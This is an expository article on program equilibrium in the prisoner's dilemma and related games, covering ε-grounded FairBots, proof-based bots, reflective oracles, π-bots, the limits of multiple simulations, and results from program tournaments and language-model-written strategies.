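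Whether simulation or proof search takes less computing depends on how the proof-based program finds its proof. Two ε-grounded FairBots need 1/ε runs per chain on average, so a smaller ε means more computing. Filan points out that two proof-based FairBots avoid this increase, because they need only go through the proof of Löb's theorem, whose length doesn't depend on ε. But this assumes that they can go directly to the proof without searching for it. With an alphabet of 20 symbols there are about 10¹³⁰ texts of 100 symbols, and a program that tried them one by one would never finish in practice. Duclaux and colleagues call the full search computationally impractical, and they determined how their programs behave by reasoning about them instead of running the searches.

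The proof-based FairBot does better against defectors, getting 1 against DefectBot compared with 0.9 for the ε-grounded version at ε = 0.1. Two proof-based FairBots are also an equilibrium in any prisoner's dilemma, while two ε-grounded FairBots are an equilibrium only if ε is small enough, at most 1/3 with the payoffs used here. The proof-based program's losses come from opponents that would cooperate but whose cooperation it can't prove. It defects against them, and an opponent that responds to its behaviour may defect in return, leaving both players with 1 instead of 3.

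Neither approach requires the players to agree on the exact program text, but both require the programs to be compatible in some ways. Two ε-grounded FairBots must be able to run each other's code, and both must cooperate when they act without running the other. Two proof-based FairBots must both search for a proof of cooperation, and their formal systems must be compatible. Filan observes that if one program uses too strong a system, the other may be unable to prove things about it. He also notes that adding conditions to a proof-based program makes it harder for other programs to prove that it will cooperate, so its programmer has a reason to keep it simple.

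### An ε-grounded FairBot against a proof-based FairBot

Players who write their programs separately might choose different approaches. Oesterheld's 2022 note shows that an ε-grounded FairBot, G, and a proof-based FairBot, B, cooperate with each other. Let P be the statement that G cooperates with B whatever random numbers G draws.

1. If P is provable, B finds the proof and cooperates with G. This follows from B's code.
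2. If B cooperates with G, then P is true. G either cooperates outright or runs B on G's text and copies the result, which is "cooperate".
3. Together, these two facts show that if P is provable, then P is true. The formal system can prove this from the code of the two programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
5. B therefore finds a proof of P and cooperates, and by step 2 G cooperates as well.

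This argument asks a system for reasoning about whole numbers to deal with a program that randomises. Oesterheld's solution is to treat G as a deterministic program with an extra input, an endless string of random zeros and ones. If ε is 1/8, for example, G cooperates outright when the first three digits are all 0. The proof has only two cases to consider, strings that begin with three zeros and strings that don't, so it needs no general theory of probability. (Proving that two ε-grounded FairBots finish with probability 1 would take more work, but B doesn't need that fact.)

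The pair also avoids the long chain of simulations that two ε-grounded FairBots can create, because B never runs G. B searches for a proof once in the real game and at most once more when G simulates it, though each search may take a great deal of computation.

An opponent of B can get at most 3, and so can an opponent of G if ε is at most 1/3. Both players already get 3, so neither can gain by changing programs, and the two programs form an equilibrium.

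The note covers two more proof-based programs. One is CIMCIC, which Critch, Dennis and Russell introduced in 2022. It cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", which is a weaker claim than "my opponent cooperates". Against an ε-grounded FairBot, this claim follows directly from the FairBot's code, as in step 2, so the argument doesn't need Löb's theorem.

The other is PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot. The ε-grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates with DefectBot, so it fails the second condition. Oesterheld relaxes that condition to "defects with probability at least θ". If θ is at most 1 − ε, the two programs cooperate. With ε = 0.1 and θ = 0.95, PrudentBot defects, and the FairBot cooperates only 10% of the time.

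With ε and θ in these ranges, any two of the four programs, including two copies of the same one, cooperate and form an equilibrium. Oesterheld takes this as evidence that the programs can cooperate despite differences in approach as well as wording. CliqueBot cooperates with none of them. The table gives the row player's average payoff for the main cases, with ε = 0.1.

| | CliqueBot | Rewritten CliqueBot | ε-grounded FairBot | Proof-based FairBot |
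|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | 3 | 1 | 1.4 | 1 |
| **ε-grounded FairBot** | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3 | 3 |
| **Proof-based FairBot** | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The note mostly ignores limits on proof length, which matter for PrudentBot. To show that a proof-based FairBot defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot has to prove that FairBot's search fails. Without length limits, it can do so in a stronger formal system, which adds the assumption that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Duclaux and colleagues studied a version in which both programs use the same system and the same limit. Whether PrudentBot and FairBot then cooperate depends on an unsolved problem about how long a proof of failure has to be. Whether this limited PrudentBot cooperates with CIMCIC, or even with a copy of itself, depends on the same problem.

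### Asking an oracle

A reflective oracle, the hypothetical device that Jessica Taylor's NicerBot consults, is a third way to avoid the regress. It answers questions of the form "does this program cooperate with probability greater than p?", even about programs that consult the oracle themselves. It answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, and may answer at random if the probability is exactly p.

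The oracle's random answers prevent contradictions. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will cooperate with probability greater than 1/2, then defects if the answer is yes and cooperates if it is no. Either fixed answer would be wrong. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program cooperates with probability exactly 1/2, which is the only case where the oracle may answer at random. No ordinary program can provide such answers for all programs, so the oracle is a theoretical tool.

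When NicerBot doesn't cooperate outright, it cooperates with the same probability as its opponent. It doesn't run any programs or search for proofs. Its action depends only on the opponent's behaviour, so it is robust in the same sense as the ε-grounded FairBot.

The random chance of cooperating outright is still necessary. Without it, the probability c that two copies cooperate would only have to satisfy c = c, so the oracle could return any value. In the interview, Filan says that plain copying might work, depending on which oracle the players use. With a positive ε, only c = 1 is consistent. Without an oracle, the ε-grounded FairBot also needs the outright cooperation to end the chain of runs.

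*Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* raises several objections to a program it also calls NicerBot, including that the program isn't a best response to itself. This version cooperates with a probability ε higher than its opponent's, so an opponent can cooperate with probability 1 − ε and still receive full cooperation. That opponent earns 3 + 2ε on average, or 3.2 when ε is 0.1. Taylor's version doesn't have this flaw, because it cooperates with the same probability as the ε-grounded FairBot against any given opponent. With the payoffs used here, it is therefore also an equilibrium when ε is at most 1/3.

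*Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* also objects that there is no obvious way to build something like PrudentBot from NicerBot, and that a general theory of decision-making would be unlikely to produce it. Both objections also apply to Taylor's version.

### Robustness as an informal idea

Nobody has yet turned robustness into a solution concept, a formal rule for picking out the solutions of a game, such as Nash equilibrium. Oesterheld recalls in the interview that a game theorist found this strange when he and his co-authors presented *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* at AAAI, an AI conference. He accepts the point and says that the title of his earlier paper, *Robust program equilibrium*, doesn't name a solution concept. He describes robustness as an intuitive idea that many people find compelling and that can be supported by concrete arguments, such as one about what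 happens when someone adds a space to a program's code. He says the programs that people consider robust all depend more on the opponent's behaviour and less on its syntax.

Strict equilibrium, a familiar strengthening of Nash equilibrium, gives the opposite ranking. It requires that a player who changes strategy always does worse. Two CliqueBots form a strict equilibrium because any other text earns at most 1, but two ε-grounded FairBots don't, because a player can add a comment to the code and still earn 3. No program equilibrium that tolerates harmless rewriting is strict, since the rewritten program earns as much as the original.

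A definition based on behaviour also has difficulties. Filan compares the problem to one in decision theory, where a test seems unfair if it penalises people for how they decide. Oesterheld replies that most people would probably agree that the outcome should depend on what the person being tested chooses, but he doubts that this condition is enough. For program games, a definition would also have to specify which changes in behaviour are harmless. If an opponent defects 5% more often, the right response probably depends on the game, and he says that game theory generally has no clear answer to such questions.

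Filan points out that two differently worded CliqueBots behave differently, so a rule based only on behaviour gives no reason to treat them alike. He suggests comparing programs only by how they treat opponents that are impartial about wording, starting from one simple program that is clearly impartial. Oesterheld replies that the definition of simulationist programs in his paper with Cooper and Conitzer has a similar recursive form and partly addresses the problem.

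## Opponents that cooperate unconditionally

The ε-grounded FairBot always cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 3, when it could get 5 by defecting. Filan thinks this is a fault for two reasons. First, most things that a program might treat as opponents aren't agents. A water bottle, for example, behaves the same way however anyone treats it, so cooperating with it gains nothing. Second, people do submit unconditional cooperators to real competitions, out of carelessness or because they misunderstand the game.

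Oesterheld agrees about water bottles but is less sure about programs. He notes that tit for tat also cooperates with unconditional cooperators, and that everyone considers it a reasonable strategy against strategic opponents. A strategic opponent might also have a good reason to submit CooperateBot.

### A ladder of programs

Among the countdown programs described earlier, FairBot-0 is CooperateBot, and each higher-numbered FairBot copies what its opponent does against the FairBot one number below. An opponent can exploit any single one of these programs, so in Oesterheld's scheme the player submits one at random.

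Suppose Column submits a program from the infinite sequence FairBot-0, FairBot-1, FairBot-2 and so on, with probabilities 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on, each 0.9 times the one before. Row's program can read Column's, so it can detect CooperateBot. Suppose it defects against CooperateBot and cooperates with every other program in the sequence.

- With probability 0.1, Column has submitted FairBot-0, and Row gets 5 instead of 3.
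- With probability 0.09, Column has submitted FairBot-1. This program runs Row's program on FairBot-0's text, gets "defect" and defects. Row's program cooperates with FairBot-1, so Row gets 0 instead of 3.
- In all other cases both programs cooperate, as they would have anyway.

Row gains 0.2 on average from the first case and loses 0.27 from the second, which leaves it with 2.93 instead of 3. Row's program can't avoid the loss by checking whether it is in a simulation, because its input is FairBot-0's text both in the real game against FairBot-0 and in the run that FairBot-1 starts.

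The same calculation applies to every program on the ladder. Defecting against one gains Row 2 if Column submitted it and loses Row 3 if Column submitted the next one, which is 0.9 times as likely, so Row loses on average. If Row defects against several programs, these losses add up, and Row loses 1 more whenever both players defect. Row therefore can't average more than 3, and gets exactly 3 by cooperating with all of them. If both players choose from the ladder, their programs always cooperate and neither player can gain by switching, so this is an equilibrium.

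More generally, each program can be 1 − ε times as likely as the one before, and the equilibrium holds as long as ε is at most 1/3. The FairBot has the same limit because it makes the same random choice as the ladder's user, but while it runs rather than beforehand. The ladder must not have a highest program, because there would be no program above it to punish a defection against it.

Whether to exploit CooperateBot therefore depends on which other programs the opponent might be. Let a be the probability that the opponent is CooperateBot, and b the probability that it is a program that punishes anyone who defects against CooperateBot. Exploiting CooperateBot is worthwhile if 2a is greater than 3b, that is, if there are fewer than two such punishers for every three CooperateBots. In the case of a water bottle, b is close to 0 because nobody is likely to be simulating how a program treats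 one.

For tournaments, Oesterheld also leans towards exploiting CooperateBots. He guesses that perhaps 30% of the entries do nothing useful and that very few people would submit anything like the ladder. If the rules revealed who wrote each program, he would want his program to be more careful with one written by someone who had published on program equilibrium. Filan worries that different people would write such a check differently and some would get it wrong.

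### Would the opponent still cooperate?

The easiest way to detect an unconditional cooperator is to read its code and check whether it uses its input. Oesterheld regards this as a trick that might help to win a tournament. The check misses any program that reads its input and then cooperates regardless.

A player wants to know whether the opponent would still cooperate if the player's own program defected. In a long repeated game, the player can defect once and see what happens. A program in a one-shot game would have to run the opponent twice, to see how it responds to cooperation and to defection. If the opponent does the same, each run starts two more. With a small ε, new runs start faster than old ones end, as happened with the cautious program that ran the FairBot twice.

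It is also unclear what input the second run should use. The opponent receives a whole program, and "this program, except that it defects" is a different program with a different text. DefectBot is one candidate, but using it can give the wrong result. An opponent that cooperates with any program containing a certain comment, whatever that program does, would defect against DefectBot, which lacks the comment. The test would then wrongly classify it as punishing defection. Filan considers running the opponent and overwriting the place in memory where it stores the result of its own simulation. He calls this hacky and isn't convinced that it answers the right question.

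A proof-based program can search for a proof of "if this program defects, the opponent cooperates" and defect if it finds one. This works against CooperateBot. But in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so this one might be true only because the program cooperates. Oesterheld sees another problem when one such program analyses another. To prove that the other will cooperate, the first may have to prove that the other won't find a proof that makes it defect. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system can't prove that it lacks a proof of a particular statement, since that would establish its own consistency.

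Whether an opponent cooperates unconditionally is clearer when programs can run each other but can't read each other's code, which is called black-box access. The opponent can then learn about a program only by calling it and seeing what it returns. Oesterheld suggests replacing the result of every such call with "defect" and checking what the opponent does. CooperateBot makes no calls, so it still cooperates. An ε-grounded FairBot defects unless it cooperates without making a call. Because the opponent can't read code, this test is the same as running it against DefectBot. However, black-box access rules out searching for proofs about the other program's code.

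### PrudentBot's test

The proof-based program PrudentBot also requires its opponent to defect against DefectBot, even though it can read the opponent's code. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz et al., 2014) introduced PrudentBot as an improvement on the proof-based FairBot. CooperateBot fails this test, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets 5.

Filan objects that this is the wrong question, because PrudentBot isn't DefectBot. Oesterheld agrees that the question is a hacky substitute, but he finds it natural to assume that a program hasn't understood the game if it cooperates with DefectBot. The ladder is a counterexample. PrudentBot defects against FairBot-0, so FairBot-1 defects against PrudentBot. PrudentBot then can't prove that FairBot-1 cooperates, so it defects too, and the same happens at every higher level. With the probabilities used above, PrudentBot averages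 1.4 against the ladder, no better than DefectBot, while the ε-grounded FairBot gets 3.

The ε-grounded FairBot also fails the original test. It passes only Oesterheld's relaxed version, which requires a high enough probability of defection. The relaxed test solves the problem for programs that search for proofs, but a program that simulates gets a single result, which is "cooperate" one time in ten when ε = 0.1.

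The test has a large effect if the FairBot itself uses it. Suppose a program cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise runs the opponent against DefectBot. If the opponent cooperates there, the program defects. If not, the program runs the opponent on its own text and copies the result, as the FairBot does. DefectBot doesn't run anything, so the test finishes quickly and doesn't multiply the runs. With ε = 0.1, the program averages 4.8 against CooperateBot.

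Two copies do much worse with each other than two FairBots. Each copy fails the other's test with probability ε, so the probability c that a copy cooperates is given by

c = ε + (1 − ε)²c,

and therefore c = 1/(2 − ε), or about 53% when ε is 0.1. A small error in the test does this much damage because the programs repeat the test at every step of the chain. They can reduce the error by running the test several times and defecting only if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot every time. Two tests raise c to about 92%, and three raise it to about 99%.

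### What won the tournaments

Alex Mennen gave contestants in his 2013 LessWrong tournament FairBot-1 as the example entry, so they had some reason to expect opponents that would check how their programs treated CooperateBot. Three of the 21 entries were CooperateBots. They were functionally identical but scored 24, 26 and 28, a sign of how much luck affected a tournament in which each pair of programs met only once. The winning program, which defected at random about 80% of the time, scored 39.

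A commenter on *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* reran the tournament 100 times to average out luck. The random program fell to third place with a mean of 35.0. A program by a contestant called Quinn came first with 37.1. It cooperated with the three CooperateBots and defected against all other programs. Quinn expected that opponents might simulate the program against CooperateBot, and wanted it to look cooperative if they did. The program also waited nine seconds before defecting, to make opponents that ran it exceed the ten-second limit, so it didn't succeed only because of how it treated CooperateBots.

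A program that was meant to copy its opponent after an extra check, but in practice always defected, came second with 36.2. Another entry ran its opponent twice against a disguised DefectBot, defected if the opponent cooperated both times, and otherwise copied the opponent. This is close to the test described above, but the program came 15th in the rerun. Its author had cut it down in a hurry because of bugs, so its rank is weak evidence about how well the test works.

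In 2014 a LessWrong user, tetronian2, organised a repeated prisoner's dilemma tournament in which eleven programs had black-box access to their opponents. Because the game was repeated, each program received two separate inputs, the program it faced and the record of past moves. A simulator could therefore also test an opponent by adding a defection to the record and seeing how the opponent reacted. In 963 of 1,000 runs of the tournament, the same three programs tied for first place. All three simulated their opponents to find out whether a defection would be punished, and they cooperated with each other throughout.

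A later contest, Manifold's *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?*, let programs both read and run each other. Entrants wrote up to 240 characters of JavaScript. Each pair of programs played between 1 and 100 rounds. In each round, both got 2 points if they cooperated and 1 if they defected; if only one defected, it got 3 and the other got 0. A program's final score was the sum of its average points per round in each match. Of 62 submissions, 42 remained after disqualifications for errors, rule-breaking and running longer than a second.

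| Program | Place | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator by the user Multicore | 1 | 85.5 |
| Tit for tat | 10 | 66.2 |
| DefectBot | 26 | 57.0 |
| CooperateBot | 42 | 42.3 |

If all 42 programs had always cooperated, each would have scored 84, and only the winner scored more than that. The winner simulated what its opponent would do in the current round, and what it would do in the next two rounds if the winner defected twice. If the simulated moves were "cooperate, defect, defect", the winner played tit for tat, and otherwise it defected. It therefore cooperated with opponents that punish defection and exploited the others.

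The code shows that the program avoided an endless loop by giving the simulated opponent the text of tit for tat instead of the program's own. An opponent that ran its input would then run only tit for tat. This gives up the FairBot's guarantee that the opponent receives the same input in the simulation as in the real game. Some entries did try to detect simulation, and Multicore used part of the 240 characters to make the simulated run look real to them.

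Defecting against CooperateBot earns 3 points in this scoring instead of 2. The field included two CooperateBots, so exploiting them accounts for only about 2 points of the winner's 19-point lead over tit for tat. Multicore gained more from other programs that ignored their opponents' moves, and from four that other entrants had written to cooperate with particular programs, including Multicore's. According to Multicore's analysis, removing the points from programs written to help others wouldn't have changed the order of the top five.

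### Programs written by language models

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write the programs. They first tested whether models could predict a program's behaviour from its code. The models read 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate with CooperateBot in all of 10 rounds. The best model, o4-mini, was right for 87.6% of them, and for 84.2% after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. The models did worse on strategies that randomise. This isn't quite a test of whether a model can spot unconditional cooperation, because tit for tat also cooperates with CooperateBot in all 10 rounds.

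The researchers then had the model Kimi-K2 write programs for both players over 10 stages, and repeated this 10 times for each pairing. In each stage the model saw the opponent's previous program and wrote a new one. The new program then played 10 rounds, with the opponent's current code given to it as text. The prompts told some players only to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively, and some to deceive the opponent where this helped. The programs used the opponent's code most in the first stage. After that they relied mainly on the record of past moves, and in the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler and came to resemble tit for tat.

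Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner report no program that ran the code its opponent had submitted. The nearest case came from the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. One program written under the deceptive prompt contained a copy of the rule its opponent had used in the previous stage. It used this copy to predict the opponent's reply to each possible move, then chose the best move. If the opponent had changed its rule, the prediction would have been wrong.

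The prompts may partly explain why the models didn't simulate. The models were told they could analyse the opponent's code with a tool for parsing Python, and the rounds of play gave the programs an easier source of information. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, using methods such as keyword searches. Over 10 matches of 20 rounds between independently written programs, 85.5% of the moves were cooperative. After both programs cooperated in a round, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. The prompt suggested tit for tat as a fallback when the analysis was inconclusive, so the programs may have kept cooperating more because of each other's past moves than because they compared code.

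## Turning repeated-game strategies into two-player programs

The ε-grounded FairBot plays tit for tat within a single round. Cooperating outright takes the place of the first round, and the simulated action takes the place of the opponent's previous move. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld translates other repeated-game strategies in the same way, for any two-player game. He calls the resulting programs ε-grounded π-bots, where π stands for a policy. A policy consists of an opening move and a reply to each action the opponent might take, and both may be random. The original ε-grounded π-bot works like this:

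```
Input: the opponent's program, this program
With probability ε: return the policy's opening move
Otherwise: run the opponent's program on this program
           and return the policy's reply to the result
```

A policy that opens with "cooperate" and replies to each action with the same action gives the ε-grounded FairBot. The prisoner's dilemma has only eight deterministic policies, because the opening move, the reply to cooperation and the reply to defection can each be "cooperate" or "defect". Two copies of a program always cooperate only if its policy opens with cooperation and replies to cooperation with cooperation. Such a program is a CooperateBot if it also replies to defection with cooperation, and the FairBot if it replies with defection.

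A more generous policy might respond to a simulated defection at random, cooperating with probability g and defecting otherwise. The program then passes on a defection with probability (1 − ε)(1 − g), and two copies form an equilibrium if this probability is at least 2/3. With ε = 0.1, g can be as high as about 26%.

### A trust game

Copying makes no sense when the two players have different actions to choose from. Take a trust game in which Player 1 has $3 and either keeps it or sends it to Player 2. If Player 1 sends the money, it triples to $9, and Player 2 is either fair and returns $5 or greedy and returns $2. The players choose at the same time, so Player 2 decides how much to return without knowing whether Player 1 sent the money.

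| | Player 2 is fair | Player 2 is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 keeps** | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| **Player 1 sends** | 5, 4 | 2, 7 |

Without programs, Player 1 keeps the money in every equilibrium. If there were any chance that Player 1 would send it, Player 2 would do best by being greedy, so Player 1 would prefer to keep it.

Now let Player 1 submit a π-bot that opens by sending, sends if the simulated Player 2 is fair, and keeps if the simulated Player 2 is greedy. Player 2 submits a program that is always fair. Player 1 gets 5, the most the game offers, so only Player 2 could want to deviate. If Player 2's program is greedy with probability d, Player 1 keeps the money with probability kd, where k = 1 − ε, and Player 2 averages

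(1 − kd)(4 + 3d) = 4 + (3 − 4k)d − 3kd².

This falls as d rises when k is at least 3/4, so the two programs form an equilibrium for ε up to 1/4. At ε = 0.1, a Player 2 who is always greedy averages 0.7 instead of 4, while Player 1 still averages 2.9.

The arrangement works because Player 2 gains only $3 by being greedy but loses $4 if the money never arrives. If a greedy Player 2 could keep $8, the gain would equal the loss, and the arrangement would fail for every positive ε because Player 1 sometimes sends the money without simulating Player 2.

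### Choosing the reply

Filan suggests that a policy can respond to an uncooperative opponent by punishing it or by choosing an action that is acceptable whatever the opponent does. Keeping the money does both in the trust game, but in other games a player may have to choose between them. Oesterheld adds a third option, which is to be slightly more cooperative than the opponent in the hope of moving both players towards a better outcome. He expects that punishment is enough to determine which equilibria are possible, but that a program meant to work with many opponents would sometimes make such concessions.

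In a game with degrees of cooperation, a long chain of simulations can build up cooperation gradually. Suppose each player contributes between 0 and 10 units to a joint project, and both submit a π-bot that opens with 0 and otherwise contributes one unit more than the simulated opponent, up to 10. The last run in a chain contributes 0, the run before it 1, and so on. With ε = 0.1, each program contributes 5.9 units on average. With ε = 0.01, the chains are longer and the average is 9.5. However, an opponent that always contributes 9 units usually gets 10 in return, so this policy can't sustain full contributions in equilibrium if contributing more leaves a player worse off.

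### What carries over from the repeated game

Oesterheld proves that the programs inherit properties of the strategies they are based on. The connection is closest for what an arbitrary opponent can earn against a π-bot.

Let s be the opponent's mix of actions when its input is the π-bot's text. The opponent's real action is one draw from s. With probability ε it meets the policy's opening move. Otherwise it meets the policy's reply to a simulated action, which is a separate draw from the same mix. Writing u for the opponent's average payoff in each case, the total is

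ε · u(s against the opening move) + (1 − ε) · u(s against the reply to s).

Suppose the repeated game ends with probability ε after each round. One player follows the policy, and the other draws a new action from s every round. The second player faces the policy's opening move in the first round and its reply to the previous draw in every later round. The game lasts 1/ε rounds on average, so the first round makes up a share ε of the expected rounds and later rounds make up the rest. Dividing the second player's expected total payoff by the expected number of rounds therefore gives the same formula. The same holds for the first player's payoff.

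So if no strategy can average more than a given amount against the policy in the repeated game, no program can average more than that against the π-bot. If two policies of this kind form an equilibrium of the repeated game in which each player repeats a single action throughout, the corresponding π-bots play those actions and form a program equilibrium.

A repeated-game strategy can sometimes do better against the policy than any program can against the π-bot, because the strategy can change its behaviour from round to round. In the prisoner's dilemma, alternating between defection and cooperation against tit for tat with ε = 0.4 averages 3.125 per round. A program that plays the FairBot receives the same text in every run, so it can choose only one mix of actions, and the best mix earns about 3.017.

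Oesterheld says in Filan's interview that a strategy and its π-bot are also equally exploitable, meaning that an opponent can out-earn the player using either one by the same amount. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the payoffs differ only when exactly one player defects, and then by 5. Tit for tat defects one round after each of the opponent's defections, so only a defection in the final round goes unpunished. The opponent therefore finishes at most 5 points ahead, or 5ε per round on average. Against the FairBot, an opponent that defects with probability d faces defection with probability (1 − ε)d. The average difference is 5εd, which is also at most 5ε, or half a point when ε is 0.1.

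Two π-bots don't always earn what their policies would earn against each other, though. Take the FairBot and the version that defects outright where the FairBot would cooperate outright. In the repeated game, their policies alternate, so exactly one player cooperates in each round, and at ε = 0.1 the player who opened with cooperation averages 2.37. In the program game, the two actions come from separate chains whose lengths are independent. Both programs therefore cooperate in about a quarter of games and both defect in another quarter, and the FairBot averages 2.12.

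### Policies that need more than one move

Most repeated-game strategies can't be written as original π-bots, because the policy receives only the opponent's most recent move. Filan gives two well-known examples. "Win-stay, lose-shift" repeats its own last move if the opponent cooperated and switches if the opponent defected, so it depends on both players' last moves. Grim trigger depends on the entire history, because one defection at any point makes it defect forever.

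A program could try to play win-stay, lose-shift by running its own code as well as the opponent's. This would take extra computing, and it could pair moves from different rounds of the repeated game. Each run draws its own random numbers, so one result might come from a chain of seven runs and the other from a chain of two. The program would then be combining its own move from round seven with the opponent's move from round two.

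A program that sees only one action also cannot enforce the probabilities with which its opponent randomises. In the earlier arrangement, Row tosses a fair coin between cooperating and defecting while Column always cooperates. CliqueBot-style programs can make this outcome an equilibrium. If Column uses an original π-bot, its simulation of Row returns "defect" half the time even when Row keeps to the arrangement. To cooperate every time, Column's policy must therefore cooperate in response to defection as well as cooperation. But that makes Column's program a CooperateBot, and Row would do better by always defecting. As Cooper and colleagues note, the original π-bots therefore cannot sustain every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's folk theorem, even with two players.

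### Why two simulations are too many

The obvious way to get more information, or to deal with two opponents, is to run two programs instead of one. The runs then multiply, as they did for the cautious program that ran the FairBot twice. If each run returns the opening move with probability ε = 0.1 and otherwise starts two more runs of the same kind, then on average there are about 357 runs ten levels down and about 127,000 twenty levels down.

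Cooper and colleagues show that this is worse than slow, because for small ε the program will probably never finish. Let f(t) be the probability that the simulations go at most t levels deep. They go no deeper than level 0 if the first run returns its opening move, so f(0) = ε. For larger t, either the first run returns its opening move or both of the runs it starts go at most t − 1 levels deeper. The two are independent, so

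f(t) = ε + (1 − ε) f(t − 1)².

For ε below 1/2, f(t) can never exceed ε/(1 − ε). It starts below this value, since ε is less than ε/(1 − ε). And if f(t − 1) is at most ε/(1 − ε), then

f(t) ≤ ε + (1 − ε) · ε²/(1 − ε)² = ε + ε²/(1 − ε) = ε/(1 − ε).

The same bound therefore applies at every depth, and so to the probability that the program ever finishes. At ε = 0.1 the bound is 1/9, or about 11%. In 10% of games the first run returns its opening move immediately, so the program finishes after simulating its opponents in only about 1% of games. A three-player game needs an action from all three programs. Their runs are independent, so all three finish in only about one game in 729.

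The programs finish with probability 1 if ε is at least 1/2, but they then ignore their opponents at least half the time. With more players, they must ignore their opponents even more often. In an n-player game, a program that runs all its opponents starts (n − 1)(1 − ε) runs on average. Keeping this average at or below 1 requires ε to be at least 2/3 with four players and 0.9 with eleven.

The same limit applies however a program decides how many simulations to start. Let m be the average number that each run starts directly.

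- If m is less than 1, the program finishes with probability 1, after 1/(1 − m) runs on average.
- If m is exactly 1 and there is some chance of starting none, the program still finishes with probability 1, but the average number of runs is infinite.
- If m is greater than 1, there is a positive probability that the program never finishes.

The proof for m greater than 1 follows the same lines as before. If a run starts j further runs with probability a_j, then f(t) = g(f(t − 1)), where

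g(x) = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + …

At x = 1, g equals 1 and its slope is m. Since m > 1, the curve lies below the line y = x just to the left of that point, so g(x₀) < x₀ for some x₀ < 1. Because g never falls as x rises, f(0) = a₀ ≤ g(x₀) < x₀, and f(t) is below x₀ whenever f(t − 1) is. The probability of finishing is therefore at most x₀.

The original π-bot starts 1 − ε runs on average, so it can barely increase that average. It could occasionally simulate twice, but only if it skipped simulation correspondingly often.

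### Three players and one simulation

In some games with three players, a single simulation is enough. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a three-player prisoner's dilemma in which each cooperator gives one point to everyone, including themselves, and each defector gets two points instead. Everyone gets 3 if all cooperate and 2 if all defect, but a player who defects alone gets 4.

Each player submits a program that cooperates outright with probability ε. Otherwise, it picks one of the other two players at random, runs that player's program and copies the result. Each run starts at most one other run, so the chain of runs ends just as it does with two players.

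Suppose Player 1 submits a program that defects with probability q. Let p be the probability that Player 2's program defects, which by symmetry is also the probability for Player 3's. Player 2's program runs Player 1's with probability (1 − ε)/2 and Player 3's with the same probability, so

p = (1 − ε)/2 · q + (1 − ε)/2 · p, and therefore p = q(1 − ε)/(1 + ε).

Player 1 gains one point by defecting and loses one point each time another player defects. The average net gain is q − 2p, which is zero or negative when ε is at most 1/3, so the three programs are an equilibrium for those values of ε. At ε = 0.1, a Player 1 who always defects averages 2.36 instead of 3. The other two players average exactly 2, the same as if everyone had defected.

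The programs can also run each other in a ring, with Player 1's program running Player 2's, Player 2's running Player 3's, and Player 3's running Player 1's. A defection by Player 1 then leads Player 3 to defect with probability 1 − ε and Player 2 with probability (1 − ε)². This deters defection for ε up to about 0.38, slightly more than random selection allows. But the players have to agree on the order. If Players 2 and 3 both run Player 1's program, and Player 1 runs Player 2's, then no one runs Player 3's, so Player 3 can defect without consequences.

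Both schemes work because nobody needs to find out who defected first. The only punishment is to defect, which hurts everyone.

### When the punisher must know who started

Cooper and colleagues describe a game in which the punisher needs to know who defected. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3 points, or defect, which gives the defector 8 points and the others nothing. Player 1 can leave the payoffs alone, which counts as cooperating, or move 3 points from Player 2 to Player 3 or from Player 3 to Player 2. Player 1's choice doesn't affect Player 1's payoff. The table lists payoffs in the order Player 1, Player 2, Player 3.

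| Player 1's action | Player 2 | Player 3 | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | 6, 6, 6 |
| Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | 3, 11, 3 |
| Takes from Player 2 | Defects | Cooperates | 3, 8, 6 |
| Cooperates | Defects | Defects | 0, 8, 8 |
| Takes from Player 2 | Defects | Defects | 0, 5, 11 |
| Takes from Player 3 | Defects | Defects | 0, 11, 5 |

Player 2 gains 5 points by defecting. A transfer would take away 3 points, and Player 3 defecting in return would take away another 3. Either loss alone is too small to deter Player 2, but the total loss of 6 makes defection unprofitable. The same is true for Player 3. Players 2 and 3 therefore have to watch each other, while Player 1 has to take points from whichever of them defected first.

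An original π-bot that runs one opponent at random can't tell which player defected first. If Player 1's program runs Player 3's and gets "defect", Player 3 may have defected first. But Player 3's program may instead have run Player 2's, found a defection and responded as it should. In that case, taking from Player 3 punishes the wrong player and gives the points to Player 2, who defected first.

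Suppose ε = 0.1, Player 1's program runs each of the other two with probability 0.45, and Player 2's and Player 3's programs run each other with probability 0.9. If Player 2 always defects, Player 3 defects 90% of the time, and Player 2 loses an average of 2.7 points as a result. Player 1 takes from Player 2 in 45% of games but gives to Player 2 in 40.5%, for an average net loss to Player 2 of only about 0.14 points. Player 2 therefore averages about 8.2 points instead of 6.

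If Player 1's program runs only Player 2's, Player 2 loses an average of 5.4 points by defecting, which is enough to deter defection. But Player 3 now has an incentive to defect. When Player 3 defects, Player 2 usually responds by defecting, and Player 1 then takes from Player 2 and gives to Player 3, which averages about 10.7 points.

No other choice of probabilities works either. Let a and b be the probabilities that Player 1's program runs Player 2's and Player 3's, and let r be the probability that Player 3's program runs Player 2's. Deterring Player 2 requires

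3r + 3(a − br) ≥ 5.

Because r is less than 1, this is possible only if a − b is greater than 2/3, so Player 1's program would have to run Player 2's much more often than Player 3's. The same argument for Player 3 requires b − a to be greater than 2/3, which contradicts the first condition.

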